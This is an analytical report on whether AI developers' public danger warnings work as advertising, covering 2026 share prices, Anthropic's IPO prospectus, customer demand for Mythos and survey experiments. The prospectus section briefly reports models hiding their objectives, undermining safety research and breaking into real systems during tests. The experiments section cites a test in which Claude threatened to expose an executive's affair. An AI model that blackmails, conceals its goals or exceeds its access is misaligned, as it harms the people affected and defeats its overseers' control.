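Slower progress is the only message that fits every row of the table. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the first two rows to Roytburg. If progress slows, Microsoft and Google can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already own. Nvidia would lose orders. David Wagner, a fund manager quoted by 刘, similarly said that lower spending on AI might hurt profits but leave companies with more cash.

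Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought the market was wrong to worry about spending. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers could catch up. This would also help explain why those companies' shares rose, and it implies that investors were placing a lower value on the companies whose leaders had issued the warning.

It is easy to explain price moves after the fact, so the table is limited evidence. Luria himself doubted that a real slowdown was coming, since no developer had announced that it would stop training models. President Trump also dismissed the warnings on Monday and said he worried about losing the race with China, which made government limits less likely. Investors may have come to see a slowdown as only slightly more likely, but that can cause a large fall in shares whose value depends on years of rapid growth.

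The security shares are the hardest to interpret. Investors may have bought CrowdStrike because they expected more attacks, which would mean they believed the warning. They may instead have expected AI developers to take longer to build products that compete with CrowdStrike's. The investment bank Evercore ISI's explanation was somewhere between the two. It said companies would still need security and monitoring even if development slowed.

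Investors in general showed little sign of expecting a catastrophe. Someone who thought AI agents might take over the internet within a year would probably not want to own shares in online retailers or banks. Yet more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, and the index lost only half a percent.

Other news made investors nervous. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and high yields make shares less attractive. Fighting in the Middle East pushed the oil price close to $110 a barrel. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) adds that traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates that Wednesday.

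Interest rates and oil prices probably explain little of the gap between chipmakers and security companies. The ten-year yield ended the day at 4.98%, compared with 4.96% on Friday, and oil ended only 1% higher. Higher interest rates would also tend to hurt both groups, since investors in both are paying for profits they expect far in the future. The AI news is a much better explanation for why one group fell 6% while companies in the other rose 13%, but it isn't possible to tell from the prices which part of that news mattered most.

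Shares fell in the two listed companies closest to the people who gave the warning. SpaceX lost 2% after Musk agreed with Amodei. SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large investment in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo according to Choe, or 13% according to The News International. Neither case supports the idea that warnings make investors value a developer more. However, most of SpaceX's business is not AI, and SoftBank's investors had just learned that OpenAI would take longer to go public.

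A cleaner test would use a warning that came without a proposal to slow down. One possible example is OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The announcement came weeks before the model went on sale, so a researcher could measure SoftBank's abnormal return that day without including the reaction to the product. This would still be only one event, and OpenAI's rating brought delays that investors might also have considered.

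### Security shares before and after Mythos

The share-price record is longer for security companies, because several of Anthropic's announcements in 2026 were directly relevant to their business. Mike Privette, who writes a newsletter about the economics of the security industry, tracks the shares of the 13 largest listed security companies. His *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (2026) compares them with the S&P 500 from 2 January.

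| Date in 2026 | 13 security companies | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | −19.8% | −4.8% |
| April low | −25.6% | |
| End of September | +74.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 November | +64.4% | +10.0% |

Privette recalls that "the market flipped out" in the week in April when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that security companies lost almost $30 billion in value. Most of the basket's 25.6% fall came before the announcement on 7 April. The basket had already lost 19.8% by the end of March, and it lost a further 7.2% of its remaining value between then and the April low.

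Some of the earlier fall was also linked to Anthropic. On Friday 27 March, investors reacted to the leak of Anthropic's draft posts, which described Mythos as a serious security risk. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5%, and Okta and Zscaler fell 6% (Stocktwits, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). A fund of security shares lost 4.5% (Nath, 2026, *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6% on Claude Mythos poses major risks*), while the S&P 500 fell about 1% (ThreatCluster, 2026, *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*). Assuming a β of 1 for illustration, the fund's abnormal return was about −3.5%.

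If Privette's basket fell as far as the fund did, the leak accounts for perhaps a fifth of its loss by the end of March. The shares had also fallen in February, when Anthropic launched a tool that scans code for security flaws. The rest probably came from a weaker stock market and wider fear that AI would take business from software companies.

Investors sold security shares after the February tool launch, which was an ordinary product release with no alarming claims, and again after the March leak described Mythos as dangerous. The simplest explanation for both sell-offs is that investors thought Anthropic was becoming a competitor. Evidence that Claude was getting better at security work was enough for them to reach that conclusion, even without a warning.

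Investors were slow to react to the official announcement. Anthropic published it on a Tuesday, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* describes the sell-off on Thursday, so a study that looked only at Tuesday would have missed it. Cybersecurity shares fell even though CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners in Project Glasswing.

In *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’*, a columnist at the trade magazine CRN guesses that investors were alarmed by a phrase in the second sentence of Anthropic's post, which said that the model's capabilities could "reshape cybersecurity". The phrase reads more like a boast than a warning.

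The March and April falls are still the best evidence from share prices that people took Anthropic's claims seriously. Investors sold shares in established companies because of a model that almost nobody outside Anthropic could use. The sales are consistent with the claims working as advertising by changing what investors believed, but they don't show that the danger made the claims more convincing, or that the same investors would have paid more for a stake in Anthropic.

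### The recovery

By 2 November the basket had more than doubled from its April low. Privette thinks investors had misunderstood the industry. After a flaw is found, a company must still approve a fix, install it and check that it works. AI models were also finding more flaws and writing more code, which gave security companies more to do. On the day of the March leak, analysts at the brokerage Stephens had similarly said that a model like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security products.

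The size of the recovery depends heavily on how Privette built the basket. He started with an equal number of shares in each company rather than an equal amount of money, so a company with a $400 share counts ten times as much as one with a $40 share. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks supplied 47.4 percentage points of the gain. The average security company probably gained much less than 64.4%. Privette also cautions that the AI announcement dates on his charts show "timing, not proof of causation".

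His explanation got some support in June from CrowdStrike, an interested party. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told analysts that Project Glasswing had set off "a deluge of customer, prospect and partner inquiries". But the shares fell 7% the next day, which Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) attributes to disappointing forecasts. The shares had risen about 90% since March and traded at almost 138 times the company's expected annual earnings, so even good forecasts could have disappointed investors, and the fall is weak evidence of what they thought of Mythos.

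Security shares fell again in October without a new danger warning. Moadel (2026), in *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread*, reports that on 16 October Palo Alto Networks was down 7% and SentinelOne 9% because investors worried about how AI companies would pay for their expansion. These falls were larger than those after the March leak. Since security shares can move this much for unrelated reasons, their prices are an imprecise measure of a warning's effect.

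The reaction also changed direction during the year. In March and April, news that AI was getting better at hacking sent security shares down. In September, a warning about hacking by AI agents, together with a call to slow down, sent them up. By then investors seem to have seen AI more as a source of customers for security companies than as a replacement for them. If the warning did help these companies, they gained from fear that an AI developer had spread, but the developer didn't necessarily gain from it.

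### News about AI risk over ten years

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025. Over that time, the share of the newspaper's articles on the subject rose from 0.31% to 7.70%. Shen sorted the articles' topics into types of risk and built a daily measure of news about each. Four types had enough material: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious people, and harm to society or the environment.

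Shen tested whether companies whose shares move with a certain kind of news earn different returns over time. A difference would mean that investors want compensation for holding shares exposed to that news. Shen found a consistent difference only for misinformation news. Buying the shares that responded most positively to surprises in misinformation news and selling those that responded least would have earned about half a percent a month more than standard models predict. The result held in all 30 versions of the main statistical test.

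The label is misleading, however. Shen found that on the days when the misinformation measure peaked, the articles were mostly about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by companies. Shen interprets this as a sign that investors cared about how clear the rules were, which would mean that regulation, rather than fear of misinformation, affected share prices.

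News about misuse had no reliable effect on returns, although this category includes much of what developers warn about. This is weak evidence that danger warnings had no lasting effect on the stock market. But the articles Shen studied end in December 2025, before Mythos and before any OpenAI model had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. Shen also studied long-run returns across the whole market, so a single finding could have raised one company's share price on one day without showing up in the data.

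### Anthropic's own value

Critics of the April announcement care most about what investors would pay for Anthropic itself. Its value rose a great deal in 2026, and Marcus and others attribute part of the rise to the warning about Mythos. When the company filed confidentially for a share offering at the start of June, Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that it might go public at more than $1 trillion.

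Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its valuation alone can't be used to judge whether the warning raised the company's value. Suppose investors always valued the company at 25 times revenue. As its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion before the announcement, its value would have risen from $225 billion to $750 billion without any warning. If the warning then added 5%, Anthropic would have gained $37.5 billion. But if investors had just become a little more optimistic and paid 27 times revenue, the value would have risen by $60 billion, and nobody could separate the two effects by looking at the final price.

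A private company also has no daily share price. Investors agree on a valuation when the company raises money, often months after the previous round, and it may have released several models and signed many contracts in between. Investors in a large funding round can usually see the company's accounts and speak to its customers, so they have the least need to infer a model's quality from a public warning. A warning might still affect smaller investors who know only what they read.

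Axios listed five things for investors to watch, and danger findings were not among them. It credited Anthropic's lead over its competitors largely to an early focus on business customers. The two items closest to safety were both possible drawbacks. One was Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation, which obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against responsible development and might lead some investors to pay less. The other was political risk, including the possibility that the federal government would require developers to show new models to regulators before release. The article is a fair sample of how financial journalists discussed the company at the time, though a short news item cannot show what investors thought.

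It is hard to tell from the share prices of Anthropic's backers how a warning affected Anthropic's value. Alphabet and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, but they are very large businesses. If a stake in Anthropic made up 5% of Alphabet's value, a 10% rise in Anthropic would lift Alphabet by only 0.5%, and Alphabet often moves more than that on an ordinary day. On the morning of 14 September, Alphabet rose and Amazon fell.

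Traders on some cryptocurrency exchanges bet on what Anthropic and OpenAI will be worth when they go public, and Taboga uses the prices of these contracts as a rough daily valuation. After the release of Kimi K3, Anthropic's valuation fell 1.8% by this measure and OpenAI's fell 5.0%. A researcher could check the same contracts around 27 March, 7 April and 14 September, if they were trading by then. Taboga warns that few people may trade them, so a handful of enthusiasts could move the price. Even if the prices were perfect, detecting an average effect of 1% would take about 32 dates, and there are only three.

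## Danger warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 19 November 2026. Before selling them, the company had to publish a prospectus for people deciding whether to buy the shares, who could sue if it misled them. This makes the prospectus a useful comparison with the warnings in Anthropic's blog posts, essays and interviews, which reach customers, officials and job applicants as well as investors.

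### What a prospectus has to contain

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, usually on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its owners. The prospectus's "Risk Factors" section lists what could make the shares a bad investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has vouched for the document's accuracy.

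Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a false statement about something important or omits a fact they needed. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks managing the sale are liable too, unless they show that they checked the contents with reasonable care. Talking to the press is much less risky. An article on the website The State of AI made this comparison in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. It argued that discussing existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic and had helped to distinguish its products.

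Legal liability raises the penalty for a bluff. In the earlier example of a developer with a weak model, the penalty was 50, and bluffing stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached one in two. A penalty of 490 would lower that threshold to one in ten. But liability only deters claims that somebody could show to be false, such as a claim that a model broke into a real company's computers, which a lawyer can check. It doesn't deter a statement that AI "could" one day be catastrophic, because nobody can disprove it.

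The law also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of. Investors who sue after losing money usually complain that the company hid a risk, seldom that it exaggerated one. Courts are also more likely to protect a company that gave specific warnings than one that used stock phrases, so companies write longer entries as well as more of them. Anthropic even listed its own openness as a risk. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), by a business professor at Tufts University, points out the company's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

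### The filing of 26 October

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. Its risk factors ran to 69,800 words, the most of any technology company in a chart in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, came next with 50,400, and Meta used 15,600. Anthropic's risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

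Length is a poor measure of alarm, however. Quantinuum's section was more than three times as long as Meta's, though few people think quantum computers might end humanity. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff, depending on a few large customers and paying for computing power. In *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), the political commentator P.M. Carpenter counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in a document he gives as 409 pages long, or about one every three pages.

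The most widely quoted warning is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, reproduced in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and makes the danger depend on developers failing to take appropriate precautions. It includes no probability and no statement of whether Anthropic shares the concerns.

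Anthropic was more direct about misuse. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. This is a dangerous capability finding about the kind of danger that outsiders find hardest to check. Publishing it in a prospectus did not make it easier to check, but the finding is somewhat more credible there than in a blog post because a false claim would be riskier for the company. However, "meaningful" is vague and could describe very different levels of help. Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around them.

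Anthropic also warned investors about misaligned models, which pursue something other than what their developers intended. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or add weaknesses to later models. It also said that models had become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. During cybersecurity tests, it reported, four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Mills describes one of these incidents, in which a model found a password, gained administrator access and opened somebody's personal information.

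Anthropic warned in its prospectus that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) lists other consequences that Anthropic connected with a severe incident, including legal liability, regulation and lost trust. Anthropic also said that it might delay, restrict or cancel a model for safety reasons, which could weaken its competitive position and its relationships with customers. The insurance warning means that shareholders could lose everything in an uninsured disaster, though an investor might also see it as a sign of the models' power.

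Chakravorti complains that Anthropic treated harm to the public only as a possible risk to itself. Risk factors largely work this way because their purpose is to explain what could hurt the investment. The risk factors are therefore likely to give an incomplete account of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are.

### Extreme or toned down

Mills called these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" (an IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first public sale of shares), and Nolan used nearly the same words. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the list "unusually exhaustive". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the prospectus closely and reached almost the opposite conclusion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and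 trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". It notes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

Mills and Nolan disagree with Mowshowitz mainly because they compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses, which seldom mention the end of humanity. Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, and found it mild. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A reader would not guess this from the phrase "concerns have been raised".

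Amodei does not always sound so worried in public either. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill all humans. So8res, who thinks Anthropic should do far more about the danger, says Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". If this account is fair, legal caution cannot be the only reason for the prospectus's mild tone.

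If danger impresses investors, a company trying to sell them shares should be at least as alarming in its prospectus as it is elsewhere. It should also discuss danger where it can choose the subject, and connect that danger with the superiority of its models. The risk factors are a weak test because Anthropic had to include them and had legal reasons to make them long. The opening pages and the founders' letter are a better test, just as OpenAI's launch page was good evidence of what OpenAI thought would attract customers.

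Those pages mostly describe AI's potential benefits. In the introduction, quoted by ABC News, Anthropic wrote that AI could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Anthropic expected AI to change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. These claims would appeal to investors who want to own something powerful, even without the danger warnings.

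In their letter, as quoted by Ortutay, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This is close to the first premise of the criti-hype argument, though the founders inferred danger from power, whereas critics expect readers to make the opposite inference. The founders then said that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

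That statement advertises the company's care more than its models' strength. Ortutay writes that AI's risk, together with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point", and that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. A warning can therefore help sell a model without making anyone think the model is more capable. A bank that already believes AI is dangerous, for example, may pay extra for a supplier that seems careful. The usual criti-hype argument focuses on exaggerated power, so it leaves out this effect. The two effects can also conflict, since a report that a model broke into somebody's computers may make the model look strong and its developer look careless.

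Anthropic added its most ambiguous warning when it amended the filing on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a new statement in the risk factors that Anthropic "may imminently" reach a threshold in its safety framework, the point at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Reaching it could bring extra safety requirements. But Mowshowitz thinks that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't do this. An investor could easily have read the new warning as a sign that the plan was working.

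Anthropic may have had little choice about including the warning. The company said the warning rested on its own internal estimates, and investors could later have accused it of hiding an important fact if it had left them out. Inventing the estimates would also have been risky. The warning is therefore fairly credible and could have helped to sell shares, but we can infer little from it about whether Anthropic intended that.

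Mowshowitz's reading fits the text better, and it is moderate evidence against the idea that Anthropic relied on fear to sell its shares. It is only moderate because securities lawyers prefer dull language whatever their client sells. But the founders could have made danger the main theme of their letter, and Anthropic opened with medicine and economic growth instead.

### The flotation

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and reached $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed just above $97, up 17% from the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), on a day when the main American share indexes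 fell to seven-month lows.

The sale shows that tens of thousands of words about risk did not deter investors, but not that the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and that growth would attract investors without any warnings. First-day rises of this size are also common, because banks often set the offer price below what they think buyers would pay.

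Every buyer had access to the same prospectus, so there is no group of investors to compare who saw the accounts without the warnings. The "existential risks" wording had also been reported before the filing became public. The software developer Manton Reece quoted a Reuters report about it on his blog on 29 September, nearly a month earlier. Share prices can respond only to news, and by November anyone who followed the company had known about this warning for weeks. Investors did react to its sales figures. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on it, fell by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out.

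The warning did not impress Reece (2026), who responded with "Yawn", put the risk to humanity at 0% and said he was tired of extreme rhetoric. In the same post, he called OpenAI's decision to scrap a model over safety concerns a good sign. He is only one blogger, but he was more willing to credit a decision that required a developer to give something up than a warning in a prospectus.

An investor could also take the extinction warning seriously and still buy. If AI destroyed humanity, shares in supermarkets and railways would be as worthless as shares in Anthropic, so the risk is no reason to buy those instead. Smaller disasters matter more to shareholders. A cyberattack that killed nobody but led to lawsuits and a ban on Anthropic's products would hurt its shares far more than most other companies' shares. The extinction warning may therefore have been among the parts of the prospectus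 least relevant to the share price, and Anthropic may have lost little by including it.

Small investors should be the most open to an advertising effect because they are the least able to study the company for themselves. The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) reports that they bought about $772 million of shares on the first day, the most for any debut in the records of the firm Vanda Research. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic raised. Their enthusiasm could have affected the price that day, but large institutions probably had much more influence on the company's value.

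### Trading since the listing

Anthropic's shares were down more than 10% at one point on their second day of trading, when AI shares were falling generally (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The News International blamed high valuations and growing competition as well as the weak market. On Monday 23 November, Anthropic fell again while other AI shares surged. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that investors disliked the number of shares that might come onto the market and the company's governance, which gives the founders 50.1% of most shareholder votes. The next morning the shares dropped 9%, to below the offer price. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) points to a rival backed by Nvidia and a warning from a well-known analyst.

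None of these explanations involves dangerous models. Journalists' accounts of why a share moved are partly guesswork, but they suggest that investors were not thinking much about danger. If the warnings raised Anthropic's value, the gain was too small or too brief to keep the price above $83 for a week.

The shares rose 10.98% on 4 December to close at $91.88, which implies a close of about $82.79 the day before, almost exactly the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports the rise but gives no cause.

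AISI published one important danger finding in this period, the Zero Energy result, on 1 December. If investors had concluded from it that OpenAI was moving ahead, Anthropic's shares should have fallen. They were below $83 on the morning of 24 November and at about $82.79 on 3 December, which shows no sign of a large and lasting loss. But these prices would not reveal a smaller reaction, or one that other news cancelled out.

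A proper event study of 1 December would be very difficult, because Anthropic had traded for only seven days and its share price was exceptionally unstable. If its unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 6%, which is plausible given the swings described above, researchers would need about 280 separate warnings to detect an average effect of 1% as reliably as 32 warnings would in the Nvidia example. Anthropic now has a daily share price, but for now researchers could detect only a very large advertising effect in it.

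## How customers and the press responded

Customers have more reason than shareholders to worry about a finding that a model is dangerous, because customers may have to run the model or defend against it. The third premise of the criti-hype argument is that people who believe such a finding pay more, invest more or defer more to the developer. In 2026 this was partly true of large organisations with networks to defend. Available experiments suggest that other managers and the general public tend to become warier of AI when they learn about its harms.

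### The scramble for Mythos

By 20 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, banks were competing for access to it. Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had told analysts they had access, and that Bank of America and Citigroup were testing the model internally. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had named publicly, and some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that "everyone is trying to gain access", though he also thought it was right to limit access.

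European banks had to wait for access to Mythos. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) appeared on 21 April, but four weeks later Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that they still had no access. European officials pressed Anthropic on their behalf, which advertising rarely leads a government to do. According to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*, the European Commission was looking for a way to let European banks and companies test their defences with the model.

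These organisations evidently believed that Mythos was powerful, and Anthropic's claims were not their only evidence. On 15 April the British government wrote in an open letter that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. Banks had another reason to test the model, because supervisors were asking them whether they understood the threat and could respond to it. Anthropic was also paying for most of the early usage, so the banks' eagerness to use the model doesn't show how much they would have paid for it.

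The bank chiefs talked about Mythos as a security tool. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said his bank was working with Anthropic and its security suppliers, and Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley expected "other competitive products" to follow. A bank that uses Mythos to find its own flaws before criminals do is buying the dangerous model for protection against such models. Nobody seems to have published evidence that banks moved unrelated work, such as drafting reports, to Anthropic because of the hacking results. Such evidence would be needed to show that the danger finding had advertised the model more generally.

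Project Glasswing quadrupled in eight weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 existing partners. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them.

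This growth is a poor measure of demand, because Anthropic decided whom to admit and did not say how many had applied. Companies rarely put staff to work on a tool they think useless, even a free one, so Anthropic's statement that each early partner soon used the model "at large scale" is better evidence, though it comes from the seller.

In the same announcement, Anthropic promoted Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws using models already on general sale. A company that could not get Mythos could buy Claude Security instead, so the warning about Mythos could have helped Anthropic sell its other models. Anthropic gave no sales figures for Claude Security.

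### Spending on protection

Security companies described a rush of worried customers. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike told analysts in June that the main question after Mythos was "Is my organization protected?", as Reuters reported. In May, S&P Global (2026) wrote that Mythos was forcing banks to tighten their defences.

Security budgets changed little. The research firm IANS surveyed 500 American security executives for a report published in September. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 55% had kept their budgets flat or cut them, and that median growth was zero. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) gives overall growth of 5% from the same survey, up from 4% a year earlier. Both figures can be right, because large increases at a minority of companies raise the total without changing the median. Many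 companies set budgets once a year, so some of these budgets probably predated Mythos.

AI was the most popular use for new money, chosen by 69% of respondents. Fear of AI attackers explains only some of this, because 91% of respondents said AI was making their teams more productive. That would be a reason to buy it even if no developer had published a warning.

WisBusiness' *Survey finds cybersecurity investments on the rise amid AI growth* (2026) gives a more dramatic figure from the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, which found that 78% of senior technology leaders were increasing security spending. That survey covered many countries and a wider range of executives. ManpowerGroup also supplies technology staff, so it benefits from news of rising demand. Alspach (2026), in *‘Not One’ CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure AI*, quotes another interested party, Chris Schueler,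 who runs the security firm Cyderes and saw the opposite. He had spent three months asking security chiefs whether they had received extra money to protect their companies' own AI systems, and none had. The IANS figures are probably the most reliable of the three, and they suggest that companies redirected money towards AI more than they increased total spending.

Some of the redirected money could reach AI developers. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reported that buyers at big companies had significantly raised their planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities. They also planned to spend more on systems that monitor employees' use of AI to guard against risks inside the company.

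### Do warnings win business customers?

No published survey seems to have asked companies whether a danger finding made them choose or avoid a particular model, and commentators have mostly guessed. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that a sales pitch that works badly on consumers could win over investors and big business customers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) agrees that business buyers saw Anthropic's warnings as diligence, but argues that they would have trusted the company anyway. If so, the warnings brought it few new customers. The commentary compares AI developers with airlines, which learned that mentioning a fear about their own product is worse than keeping quiet.

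The headline of Olson's May column, *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (2026), suggests that dangerous capability findings put customers off. Yet the column opens with Dario Amodei due to meet 50 heads of large European companies at an English mansion. Executives can be uneasy about a supplier and still want to hear from it, especially if they expect its model to affect their security whether or not they buy it.

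Anthropic warns of risks far more than OpenAI does, which allows a rough comparison. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of statements, posts and articles by the two companies and their chief executives. In 2026, about five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue still grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, so its warnings cannot have driven away most potential customers. They may have attracted some, but revenue can't show whether they did, because the companies' products differ in so many other ways.

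### What experiments have found

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the product's quality, but none seems to have tested a developer's own capability finding by itself. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. In a side test, the researchers asked 97 Americans with no computer science background for their views before and after reading excerpts about the dangers of AI. One excerpt came from an Anthropic report in which Claude, in an artificial test, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The others came from a research overview of catastrophic risks and a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

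Readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculated that the answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. But a combined measure of readers' belief that AI will match or replace human workers showed no rise, and the answers were seven times more likely if opinions hadn't changed. That measure should have increased if the excerpts had made readers think AI was more capable.

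The combined measure is imperfect because it mixes questions about AI's ability with questions about whether people would prefer it to a human. The evidence was inconclusive on the separate questions about whether AI would equal doctors and teachers. The questions on safety testing differed before and after the reading, so part of that change may come from the wording. A modest change can produce a huge Bayes factor, because a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change. Nobody can tell how much the Anthropic excerpt contributed, and it described a model misbehaving rather than scoring highly on hacking.

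*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which asked managers whether they intended to adopt AI or recommend it at work, a measure closer to a purchase. About 2,000 British and American managers first watched one of three two-minute videos, assigned at random. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

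The displacement video resembles a danger finding in one way, since a system that can take people's jobs must be capable. It reduced managers' intention to adopt or recommend AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the average of the neutral group. They thought AI was both riskier and less beneficial, and the two changes contributed about equally to the drop in intention. The productivity video, which was much like a boast, had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI.

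This fits the idea that bad news influences people more than praise does, but here the bad news reduced the intention to buy. The result may not apply to hacking, because managers may have been protecting their own staff, and a security chief who reads that a model can break into networks has no similar reason to reject it. Merritt and colleagues also measured intentions, which people do not always act on.

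Warnings attached to a chatbot have had smaller effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels that described a chatbot as sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The labels lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15, but did little to stop people following its advice. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people who used a tool that alerted them to risks in chatbot answers rated the answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots barely changed. Both sets of warnings described faults rather than dangerous skills, so they were very unlikely to make the product look more powerful. Still, the studies show that people can become more critical of a product without using it much less.

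Researchers could test the criti-hype argument directly by showing two groups of business buyers the same hacking score, presented to one group as a benchmark result and to the other as a danger warning, and asking both what they would pay for the model. About 700 buyers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Until somebody runs this test, the existing experiments count against the third premise for ordinary managers and the public, but do not settle whether it holds for security buyers.

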